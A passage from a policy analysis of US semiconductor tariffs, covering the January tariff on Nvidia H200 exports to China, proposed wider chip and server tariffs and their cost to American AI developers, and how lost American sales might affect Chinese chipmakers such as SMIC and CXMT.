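The 25% tariff may come to less than 25% of the sale price, because it is charged on the customs value. If Nvidia buys finished H200s from a contract manufacturer and imports them itself, the customs value may be what it pays the manufacturer, which is far less than the Chinese customer pays Nvidia. Across all its products, Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If the customs value were a quarter of a $30,000 selling price, the duty would be $1,875, or about 6% of the sale.

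### Could the chips avoid the tariff in a foreign-trade zone?

A foreign-trade zone is a site in the United States that customs law generally treats as foreign territory for tariff purposes. A company can bring goods into a zone, work on them and export them without paying duty. If a laboratory could test H200s in a zone, Nvidia might avoid the tariff.

The duty doesn't apply to chips that go from a foreign-trade zone to China, because it is due only "upon entry for consumption", which means when goods leave the zone for the American market. The proclamation does require chips to enter the zone with "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff classification on arrival. This prevents an importer from lowering the duty by building the chips into a different product before they enter the American market.

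The Commerce rule closes most of this gap. It requires the laboratory to work in the "customs territory of the United States", and a foreign-trade zone is outside that territory. The chips therefore have to leave the zone for testing, and at that point the tariff would normally apply.

Exporters may be able to avoid most of the tariff by sending only a sample of their chips for testing. Suppose an exporter keeps 10,000 H200s in a foreign-trade zone and sends only 100 of them to the laboratory. The other 9,900 would never enter US customs territory, but they would still count as exports from the United States because American export controls treat the zone as part of the country. At a duty of $7,500 per chip, the exporter would owe $750,000 instead of $75 million.

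Another possible route is temporary importation. Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule lets companies import some goods for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and export the goods within a set time. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) confirms that chapter 98 entries generally keep their usual terms under this tariff. But temporary importation isn't available for goods imported for sale, and CBP could argue that chips with a buyer waiting in China are imported for sale.

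Nvidia doesn't appear to be using either route. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) told investors that any H200s it ships under the licensing programme are subject to the 25% tariff. Trying to avoid the tariff would be risky, because BIS decides on each licence individually and could refuse the next one.

### Is it an illegal tax on exports?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the licensing system, forbids fees in connection with licence applications.

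The 15% plan was vulnerable on both counts because it would have taken a percentage of export revenue from a company that needed a licence. The government could have called the payment a fee instead of a tax, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence for a harbour charge on exports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). That charge was based on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with how much the exporter used the harbour. Nvidia's revenue has just as little to do with the cost of processing its licence application, and a fee would have conflicted with the licensing law anyway. The government could also have argued that Nvidia had agreed to pay, but a company that needs a licence to export can't easily refuse.

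The January tariff gives the government a much better defence. The duty is on imports, which Section 232 allows the president to tax, and the importer owes it even if BIS later refuses an export licence. The bank with the 20-megawatt data centre would owe it without exporting anything. Drawback is a benefit that Congress created by statute, and refusing to refund an import duty isn't the same as imposing an export duty.

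A challenger would ask the court to look at the whole arrangement. The government allows the chips to be exported to China only if they first enter the United States, then taxes them on entry. It exempts most of the companies that would use the chips domestically, and it does not refund the duty when the chips are exported. Five weeks before the tariff, the president had also announced a 25% fee on sales to China. The challenger could cite *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), in which the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents because it was in effect a tax on the exports.

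The challenger could also argue that the tariff does nothing for national security under Section 232, because a chip that passes through a laboratory on its way to Shanghai doesn't make American industry more dependent on foreign supply. The proclamation's rationale is that imports are a threat when they don't help build the American technology supply chain. That rationale is weak, but courts have usually given presidents wide discretion under this law.

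The government should win on the licence-fee ban, because the duty doesn't depend on applying for a licence. The outcome of the export-tax argument is harder to predict. A judge who looks only at when the duty becomes due would treat the tariff as an import tax, but the challenger has a good case if the judge considers who was meant to pay it. Nvidia is the most obvious challenger, but it may be reluctant to sue because it relies on the government for its export licences.

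### What the tariff does to a Chinese buyer

Suppose a Chinese company has $1 billion to spend on H200s at $30,000 each, and the customs value is also $30,000. Without a tariff, it can buy 33,333 chips. If Nvidia adds the full 25% duty to the price, each chip costs $37,500 and the company can buy 26,667, or 20% fewer. In general, a tariff of t that the seller passes on in full cuts the number of chips a fixed budget can buy by a fraction t/(1 + t).

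| Situation | Price to the buyer | H200s bought | Duty collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $30,000 | 33,333 | None |
| Buyer bears the 25% tariff | $37,500 | 26,667 | $200 million |
| Nvidia bears the 25% tariff | $30,000 | 33,333 | $250 million |
| BIS refuses the licence | No legal sale | 0 | None |

Nvidia has absorbed the cost of the tariff. It told investors that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to customers and didn't expect to in future. The tariff has therefore reduced Nvidia's profit on each sale without reducing the number of chips a Chinese company can afford. It might still reduce sales if the remaining profit were too small for Nvidia to keep selling, but a chip that sells for four times what it costs to make still earns a large profit even after a $7,500 duty.

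A licence refusal blocks the whole legal purchase. The buyer keeps its $1 billion and could spend it on Chinese accelerators, rented computing power abroad or smuggled chips, so it loses less computing power than the 33,333 H200s would have provided. A refusal is still a much bigger obstacle than a 25% charge, especially one that the seller pays.

Scarcity has raised prices far more than the tariff could. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. This is about $112,500 per chip, including the rest of the server, so $1 billion buys fewer than 9,000 H200s.

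### How many H200s China has bought

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Beijing hadn't approved any purchases, and one proposal would have required buyers to take a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

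By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None had yet received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, because the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials were reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they were in the United States. If so, routing the chips through the United States, which allows Washington to collect the tariff, also gave Beijing a reason to block the sales.

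In late August, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia had shipped the first licensed H200s to China. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Earlier in the year, it had taken a $400 million charge for H200s and related orders that it no longer expected to need.

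Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the company's revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed data-centre products in the Hopper family, not just the H200, so H200 sales may have been lower. If the full amount came from H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them.

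China limited imports of H200s. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to CNA. Officials wanted companies to train models on H200s and use Chinese processors to run the finished models. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

CNA's sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but the company reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed sales over the two quarters. Nvidia might not yet have recorded most of them as sold, some might have come through other channels, or the sources might be wrong. The revenue figures are a safer guide to the size of the licensed trade.

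The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had meanwhile ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA. At list prices, the orders were worth over $35 billion, more than ten times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its sales forecast didn't include any either. She gave no reason for the halt, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she didn't say whether it was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had left the week before, and that the day before her announcement the administration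 had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

Nvidia's sales give a rough limit on the government's revenue from them. If all $3.3 billion was for H200s and the customs value matched the selling price, a 25% duty would come to about $820 million. If the customs value was a quarter of the selling price, the duty would be about $200 million. The total would be lower if some of the sales were of other Hopper products outside the tariff windows, and higher if Nvidia had imported H200s that it had not yet sold. Even $200 million is far more than the $7.5 million that a 15% share of the H20 sales would have produced.

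## What wider chip and server tariffs would cost American AI developers

Few American AI developers pay the January tariff. Imports for large data centres are exempt, and newer chips such as the B200 exceed its performance ranges. The Trump administration is now considering a wider tariff that could cover far more chips, along with the servers and laptops that contain them.

### The plan reported in August 2026

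On 27 August Politico described the wider tariff, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, four of them said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to give each company a duty-free allowance of imported chips, based on how much it had committed to produce in the United States. Commerce officials had also indicated privately that the January exemptions for data centres, research, startups and consumer devices might end, and were discussing phasing in the tariff.

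The Standard noted that Reuters could not verify the report, and Politico wrote that the plan could still change substantially. Lutnick confirmed part of the plan on 2 September. Asked on CNBC whether he favoured linking tariff relief to investment in American chipmaking, he said "It's exactly right", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The claim that the tariffs could reach laptops and servers still comes only from unnamed sources.

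In the January proclamation, published in the Federal Register, the president said only that he "may consider" broader tariffs. The government had not announced the wider tariff by 26 November, according to *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In early December 2026 it was still a plan with no published rate or starting date.

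### One American chip for every imported one

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was already considering linking duty-free imports to American production. Officials wanted chip companies to make as many chips in the United States as their customers imported, and a company that fell short over time would owe a tariff. A company that promised to make a million chips in the United States would get credit for them while it built the factory, so that it and its customers could keep importing duty-free.

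Like a per-chip duty, a rule that matches imported chips to domestic ones by count doesn't take price into account. A company could make a million five-cent voltage regulators in Texas, worth $50,000 in total, to match a million imported accelerators worth $30 billion. Matching by value would prevent this, but customs would then have to value the chips inside finished products.

### Taiwan's duty-free quota

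The United States has already promised Taiwan a version of this arrangement. Under a January 2026 agreement, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without Section 232 duties during the approved construction period, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Imports above that quota during construction get a reduced rate, and the multiple drops to 1.5 once the factory is complete, according to Manufacturing Dive.

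Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in November that this reduced rate would be at most 15% and would not be added to other duties, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. If the United States sets a lower general rate, Taiwan gets that instead.

Suppose a company plans a factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free. Afterwards, it can import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 at the factory, so its duty-free supply to American customers stays at 50,000.

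The benefit to AI developers depends on whether TSMC, Nvidia, the server manufacturer or the importer gets to use the quota. In The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), a trade lawyer expects TSMC to use its quota to strengthen relationships with key customers.

If the quota is too small to cover every buyer, those outside it could owe up to $4,500 in duty on a $30,000 accelerator. TSMC or Nvidia could then charge buyers inside the quota almost $4,500 extra, because their only alternative would be to buy a chip subject to the duty. Even a quota that covered most chips might therefore raise the price of nearly all of them.

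South Korea has a vaguer promise of terms no less favourable than those in future agreements covering comparable chip trade. Lutnick has threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that don't invest in the United States. South Korea's SK Hynix alone had more than 56% of the market for high-bandwidth memory in early 2026. An accelerator could qualify for TSMC's quota but contain memory from a company without a quota, so officials would need a rule for chips with several makers.

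### Technology exemptions in the November proposals

The Section 301 duties that the US Trade Representative proposed in November 2026 would largely exempt AI hardware. A Barron's article carried by Mint lists servers, smartphones, personal computers, storage, chips and most chipmaking equipment as exempt for the European Union and 12 other economies. At the proposed 15% rate, the exemption would save an importer up to $900 million on $6 billion of data-centre servers from Taiwan.

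Importers would pay a tariff of up to 10% on technology from China. Some parts for chip-testing equipment aren't exempt, and neither are lithium-ion batteries, which many data centres use for backup power. The final decision is due by 11 March 2027.

These exemptions don't protect developers from a wider Section 232 tariff. According to National Law Review, the proposals for every economy except China leave out goods already subject to Section 232 duties, including semiconductors, so that importers don't pay twice. A laptop exempt from the new Section 301 duty could still be subject to a Section 232 duty later.

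### From the import duty to the price of computing

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and spends 60% of that on imported servers. If the servers owe a 25% duty and the company bears all of it, the cost rises by $1.5 billion. In general, the added cost is

C × m × g × t × p

where C is the cost before the tariff, m is the share spent on imported servers, g is the share of those servers that the tariff covers, t is the rate, and p is the share of the duty that suppliers pass on to the buyer.

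| Share of imported servers covered | Buyer bears all of the duty | Buyer bears half of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| 50% | $750 million | $375 million |
| 10% | $150 million | $75 million |

Charging the duty only on the chips inside the servers would save developers very little. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that chips make up as much as 87% of the value of servers in AI data centres. A 25% duty on that share would still add about $1.3 billion.

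A cloud company also couldn't reduce the duty by buying the accelerators itself and giving them to the server manufacturer, because under customs law the server's dutiable value includes the value of parts that the buyer supplies free of charge.

Nvidia absorbed the January tariff on its H200 sales to China, and it earns enough on each chip to do the same for American customers. But it would have little reason to do so while buyers in other countries would pay full price. If the tariff cut American demand enough to leave chips unsold, Nvidia would have to lower its prices, and the buyer's share of the tariff would fall. It is therefore reasonable to assume that American buyers would pay the full tariff while accelerators are scarce, but less so if the shortage ends.

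An AI developer that rents computing power pays the duty through the rental price. Suppose the servers last five years, the rest of the data centre lasts fifteen, and electricity and staff cost $300 million a year. The data centre then costs about $1.77 billion a year to own and run, excluding interest. Spreading the $1.5 billion duty over five years adds $300 million a year, or 17%. If the owner passes all of that on, the developer can buy about 15% less computing with the same budget. The owner pays the duty again when it replaces the servers, unless it can buy American ones by then.

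Data-centre builders already pay tariffs on metals, but these matter much less than wider chip and server tariffs would. CSIS reports that the April 2026 revision of the metals tariffs left out accelerator cards and server racks, so the duties fall mainly on structural steel and some cooling equipment.

### How much hardware the wider tariff could reach

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the customs category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that almost none of this paid the January tariff. A 25% duty on all of it would have come to about $36 billion.

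Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption with sparing AI companies from the tariff, but removing it wouldn't be enough to collect tens of billions of dollars from them. The government would also have to extend the tariff to newer chips.

### The industry's estimate of $90 billion a year

The most detailed cost estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, that would pay much of the tariff. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes a 25% duty on chips and everything that contains them, with no exemption for data centres.

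CCIA estimates that computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending and that the United States imports 80% of it. Multiplying these figures by the 25% rate gives a tax of 15.6% on data-centre construction. CCIA puts planned American spending for 2026 to 2030 at $2.25 trillion, based on a McKinsey forecast, so the tariff would cost $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year, if nobody changed their plans.

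It then assumes that some projects would move abroad, slip past 2030 or disappear:

| Type of builder | Share of planned spending | Share of its spending lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies using their own money | 60% | 10% |
| Developers and AI companies that rely on borrowing | 30% | 40% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% |

Together these come to 20% of the total, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA treats each dollar of lost construction as a dollar of lost GDP, which gives $90 billion a year, or 0.29% of American GDP. It then uses a standard rule relating GDP to unemployment to estimate that 243,000 jobs would be at risk.

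The $70 billion tax bill based on CCIA's forecast is credible, because trade data give almost the same figure. Doubling the imports for the first half of 2026 gives about $286 billion a year, and a 25% duty on that would be about $72 billion.

CCIA's estimate of lost projects is a guess, because it chose the percentages instead of estimating them from how builders responded to past cost increases. Companies that rely on borrowing account for 12 of the 20 percentage points of lost projects. CCIA argues that their shareholders typically expect to earn 11% to 19% a year, so a 15.6% cost increase would use up roughly all of that return. But this compares a one-off cost with an annual return. A project that earned 15% a year on its original cost would still earn about 13% on the higher cost. Debt makes the drop larger for shareholders, but CCIA doesn't calculate by how much. If these companies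 abandoned 20% of their plans instead of 40%, total losses would fall from $450 billion to $315 billion.

The GDP figure also looks too high. By CCIA's percentages, only about 38 cents of each construction dollar is spent on things made in the United States. CCIA raises this to 65 cents by including the profits that American designers such as Nvidia earn on imported chips, then multiplies by 1.7 for knock-on effects. Yet Nvidia would keep those profits if a project moved to Canada and bought the same chips there. Excluding them, the loss would be about $58 billion a year. The government would also collect roughly $280 billion in duty over five years on the projects that went ahead, and CCIA doesn't consider how that money might be used.

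CCIA also estimates that a 10% tariff would halve the GDP loss to $45 billion a year, and that exempting servers but keeping the 25% duty on chips would reduce it to $36 billion. But under that exemption, a company that imported accelerators to build servers in Texas would pay the duty, while one that imported finished servers from Mexico would not.

### Other estimates

The CSIS study isn't independent, because CCIA helped pay for it. CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add about $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout, though it doesn't expect the government to go that far. That figure appears to treat every chip as imported. CSIS also estimates that the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses, which would bring the extra cost down to $864 billion. Under the same two assumptions, a 25% tariff would add between $216 billion (60% imported)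 and $360 billion (all imported).

CSIS also considers a tariff that exempts companies with American factories or plans to build them. It expects this to add very little to the cost of data centres, since Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud companies have committed to manufacturing in the United States. The added cost could therefore range from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on how generous the tariff offset is. The administration hasn't published the rules for the offset.

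The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that also has technology companies among its donors, has a separate model. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates that a blanket 25% tariff on finished chips would reduce GDP growth by 0.19% in the first year and 0.60% by the tenth. The first-year figure is close to CCIA's 0.29%, but ITIF models how higher chip prices affect the whole economy, while CCIA counts only lost data-centre construction.

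The results depend heavily on which products the tariff covers. An earlier ITIF paper, *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by 1.4 Trillion* (2025), estimates that a 25% tariff would raise just $21 billion over ten years and reduce other tax revenue by $186 billion. At 25%, raising $2.1 billion a year takes only $8.4 billion of imports, but customs recorded $40 billion of chip imports in 2024. ITIF must expect chip imports to fall dramatically or the tariff to miss most of them. Either way, its revenue estimate is a poor guide to a tariff that includes servers.

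### Would the tariff bring factories to the United States?

The administration argues that depending on foreign chips is dangerous and that companies will build in the United States to avoid a large duty. CCIA itself says Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. A war or blockade that stopped Taiwanese exports would do far more damage to American AI developers than a 25% duty.

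A 25% duty would probably be large enough to make producing accelerators in the United States cheaper than importing them. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that chips cost 50% more to make at its Arizona plant than in Taiwan. If a $30,000 accelerator costs $7,500 to make, producing all of it in the United States might add $3,750, while the duty on an imported one would be $7,500. Production of cheaper chips is harder to move because manufacturing makes up more of their price. CSIS estimates that, even after subsidies, a plant for older logic chips costs 10% more to build and 35% more to run in the United States than in Taiwan.

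Time is a bigger obstacle. CSIS reports that American chip factories take more than three years on average from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than factories in Taiwan. A company that began permitting in January 2027 would probably not produce chips until 2030. Until then, developers would pay the duty on most of the servers they bought because they would have no American alternative.

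Even a processor made in the United States might be subject to the tariff. TSMC could make the chip in Arizona and send it to Taiwan to be packaged with Korean memory, and a manufacturer could then build it into a server in Mexico. A tariff on the imported server's full value would tax the American work too, unless the offset gave credit for it.

Announced investment is the best evidence in the tariff's favour. TSMC's planned American investment has grown from about $65 billion in 2024, when it won a CHIPS Act grant, to $265 billion now. The Taiwan agreement includes $250 billion of direct investment and at least $250 billion of credit guarantees, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Taiwan negotiated this partly to secure relief from a tariff that doesn't yet exist, which suggests the threat alone has some effect.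 But demand for AI chips rose sharply over the same period, and TSMC would have wanted more factories anyway.

Subsidies had already attracted substantial investment. CSIS credits the CHIPS Act with stimulating more than half a trillion dollars of private spending, and cites a projection that American chipmaking capacity will roughly triple between 2022 and 2032. CCIA's estimate of the tariff's cost to data-centre builders is nine times the law's $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, although most of the tariff cost would be revenue for the government, while the incentives are government spending.

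A subsidy also comes with a contract, while a president can remove a tariff by proclamation. The next president takes office in January 2029, before a factory planned in 2027 is likely to open. A company that expects the tariff to end may announce a factory, use its duty-free quota and build slowly. The offset would need deadlines, with repayment from companies that missed them.

CSIS suggests exempting chips for data centres for five years, then introducing the tariff as American factories reach set production levels. This would spare developers a charge they can't avoid. It would also reward chipmakers for falling behind, because the tariff would start later if they built fewer factories. A fixed starting date would give them more reason to build sooner.

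### When the tariff makes factories more expensive

The wider tariff could also raise the cost of the factories it is meant to encourage, since the Section 232 investigation covers chipmaking equipment. If a company built a $20 billion factory in Arizona and spent $8 billion of that on imported machines, a 25% duty would add $2 billion, or 10%, to the factory's cost. That would roughly double the gap in construction costs between the United States and Taiwan. The company couldn't avoid the duty by buying American lithography machines, because nobody in the United States makes the most advanced ones.

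Officials can exempt this equipment, and Taiwan expects them to. Cheng said companies investing in the United States would be exempt from duties on the materials and equipment they need, and that their Taiwanese suppliers would benefit too. The two governments are still negotiating the list of exemptions.

A separate 15% tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar panels, was due to take effect on 4 December 2026. It also exempts chip companies with American investments, according to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026).

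### Taxing the lead that export controls protect

The United States restricts chip exports partly so that American AI developers will have more computing power than Chinese ones. A tariff on servers would work against this, because American developers would pay it and Chinese developers would not.

In the earlier example, a fixed budget bought about 15% less computing. If American developers' computing power would otherwise double every year, that reduction would set them back by just under three months. That delay matters, but Chinese companies face much larger obstacles. By October 2026, scarcity had pushed H200 prices in mainland China to nearly four times the $30,000 assumed here. The tariff would offset a small part of the advantage that export controls give American developers.

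A wider tariff would have a larger effect if it drove data centres abroad. An American company can import servers into Canada or Ireland without paying a US duty. Its developers could still use them over the internet, so the United States wouldn't necessarily lose its lead in AI. But more of the most advanced chips would be in countries where American officials have less power to check who uses them.

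In November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Days earlier, his administration had placed limits on foreign data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies. Trump gave no rate or legal basis for the tax. If he imposed it alongside a server tariff, developers would pay more whether they built at home or abroad.

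Giving data-centre builders their own tariff offset would avoid most of this conflict. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) argues that companies investing in AI infrastructure should qualify, as well as those building chip factories. However, this would make the tariff less effective at bringing chip production to the United States. Cloud companies are the biggest buyers of accelerators, and they would have little reason to pay more for chips made in Arizona if they could earn relief by building data centres they had planned anyway.

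## Whether losing American sales would slow Chinese AI chipmaking

While a tariff on servers would make AI development more expensive in the United States, a component tariff on Chinese foundational chips might make it harder in China. Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, revenue and production experience, and might then invest less in AI accelerators and HBM. Phillips-Robins defends his tariff as protection against a cutoff and doesn't make this argument, but reduced Chinese investment in AI hardware would be a useful side effect.

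Tariffs might not slow Chinese AI chipmaking. American buyers may keep their Chinese suppliers, other customers may buy the chips that Americans no longer do, or the chipmakers may pay for AI work from other sources.

### How much revenue is at stake

The revenue a chipmaker loses is

R × e × s

where R is its total revenue, e is the share exposed to the American market, and s is the share of those buyers, weighted by spending, who switch to other suppliers. If 10% of revenue is exposed and half of those buyers switch, the company loses 5%. On revenue of $10 billion, that is $500 million a year.

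SMIC matters most here because it makes AI processors as well as foundational chips. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.3 billion, of which 11.6%, or about $1.1 billion, came from America. By the third quarter of 2026 the American share had fallen to 7.8%, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. The share fell mainly because Chinese sales grew faster. Based on the regional shares given by AnySilicon, quarterly American sales fell only from about $285 million in the second quarter of 2025 to about $249 million.

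The other large Chinese-owned chipmakers are Hua Hong, a foundry that specialises in older processes, and two memory makers. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and YMTC makes NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. Hua Hong earns 77% of its revenue in China, according to Feng's *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (2026), so American customers can't account for more than 23%. CXMT earned only 3% of its 2025 revenue overseas, not counting Hong Kong, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

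| Company | Recent revenue | Share of sales used as e | Loss if half of it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | $3.2 billion (July to September 2026) | 7.8%, America | 3.9% |
| Hua Hong | $1 billion (July to September 2026) | 23%, everywhere outside China | 11.5% at most |
| CXMT | About $40 billion (January to September 2026, forecast) | 3%, overseas without Hong Kong (2025) | 1.5% |
| YMTC | About $7 billion (January to March 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

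At its current rate of sales, SMIC would lose about $500 million a year.

### American customers and the American market

These figures show who buys the chips, but a component tariff depends on where the finished product goes. An American company may have SMIC make a voltage regulator that ends up in a German washing machine. SMIC would apparently count the sale as American revenue, yet no US tariff would apply. Yicai mentions speculation that Apple is testing CXMT's memory for devices sold in China. If Apple bought the memory for those devices, CXMT would gain a large American customer, and the tariff would not apply to those sales.

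Counting only direct American sales can also understate a chipmaker's exposure to the tariff. CXMT's main customers include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). If Lenovo puts CXMT memory in a laptop for an American office, CXMT records a Chinese sale that the tariff could affect. Lenovo is probably the main route to American buyers, because the phone brands sell few or no phones in the United States.

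The earlier estimate that American imports contain $1 billion to $2 billion of Chinese chips a year gives a rough check on the 10% exposure used for SMIC in the formula. The upper figure is about a fifth of SMIC's 2025 revenue, so if SMIC had made all the chips and received their full price, losing half of those sales would cut its revenue by 11%. But SMIC doesn't make all of them, and a foundry receives only part of a chip's price, so its exposure is probably well below a fifth and 10% is a reasonable guess. The estimate is less useful for memory, because it uses 2024 data and memory prices have since risen several times over.

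### Who would buy the chips instead

A lost American order does the most damage if it leaves a production line idle. SMIC's lines were 97.3% full in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said Chinese demand had grown so fast that the company reallocated capacity to meet it, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). He also relayed an industry view that there will be a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028.

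If other customers replace a fraction f of the lost sales at the same price, the loss becomes

R × e × s × (1 − f).

If half of the buyers behind the exposed 7.8% of SMIC's revenue switched suppliers, and SMIC replaced four-fifths of their orders, its revenue would fall by 0.8%. SMIC would depend on Chinese customers for the replacement orders, because it earns only 1.4% of its revenue outside China and America.

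Memory makers might lose even less. Samsung, SK Hynix and CXMT make ordinary DRAM to common standards, so a laptop maker can change memory suppliers more easily than it could for a specialised voltage regulator. If a tariff led Lenovo to replace CXMT memory with Samsung's in its American laptops, Samsung would have less to sell to Chinese phone makers, who could buy from CXMT instead. CXMT's revenue might hardly change.

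That is an inference, but current prices support it. A source told Yicai that CXMT's phone memory costs nearly the same as SK Hynix's, and a merchant in Shenzhen said that some CXMT products cost more than Samsung's because supply is tight. With no Chinese discount, even a small tariff should send American-bound orders to Samsung. But a buyer who went to CXMT because the Korean companies had nothing left to sell would have to pay the duty.

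Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to replace lost American orders during a glut. The worst time to lose them may be after 2028, if the shortage has ended and the factories now under construction have opened.

### What SMIC did when its revenue fell

The theory also assumes that a chipmaker with less revenue invests less. According to SMIC's accounts, its revenue fell by 13% in 2023, over three times the loss in the table, and its profit fell by almost half. It still increased capital spending by 24%, from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, and its spending on research and development fell by less than 4%.

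The comparison is imperfect because SMIC had planned some of that spending when business was better, and it had reason to buy foreign machines before export controls tightened. A permanent loss of customers might also discourage investment more than a bad year does. Still, SMIC's experience in 2023 suggests that a 4% loss would be unlikely to stop an AI project.

SMIC can do this because its spending isn't limited to what it earns. In 2025 it spent $8.4 billion on factories and equipment, but its operations generated only $3.2 billion in cash. It covered the gap partly from savings and new borrowing, and partly with $1.9 billion from minority shareholders in its subsidiaries. Caixin Global's *SMIC revenue rises as profit slips on expansion costs* (2026) reports that SMIC planned to spend about $8.1 billion in 2026.

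Much of the outside money comes from the state. In UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026), Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, counts $2.72 billion in government grants to SMIC from 2018 to 2025. That includes $473 million in 2025, when tax breaks saved it another $220 million. National and local funds also take minority stakes in its new factories. Tung warns against adding these investments to the grants when judging SMIC's profits, since they buy shares, but they do help show how much it can afford to build. Grants, tax breaks and the $1.9 billion from minority shareholders came to about $2.6 billion in 2025, or five times the $500 million a year that SMIC might lose.

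Losing that $500 million in revenue would hurt SMIC more if its production lines sat idle than if it had avoided building the unneeded capacity. Materials cost SMIC only about 5% of its wafer revenue, so idling a line saves very little. Nearly all the lost revenue would be lost cash, equal to about 6% of SMIC's capital spending. If SMIC avoided building the capacity, it would lose only the profit, about $105 million a year at its 2025 gross margin of 21%.

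The cuts also might not fall on AI. USTR found that Chinese chip companies have little freedom to ignore the government's targets. If money became scarce, Beijing could keep funding advanced chips and delay a factory for display drivers. The state would have to find more money or give something up, but the amount would be small compared with what it already spends.

### Memory makers with plenty of money

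CXMT lost 5.28 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, yet it kept upgrading its products. Liao's *CXMT IPO* reports that the newer DDR5 type rose from 32% to 71% of its DDR products between 2023 and 2025. The Standard's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion* reports that state-owned shareholders held 36.29% of the company before it listed on the stock market.

CXMT no longer needs much help to fund a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) programme, and could afford one even if it lost 5% of its revenue. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) says the company forecast a profit of at least 131 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion, for the first nine months of 2026. CXMT also raised $8.6 billion from its share sale in July.

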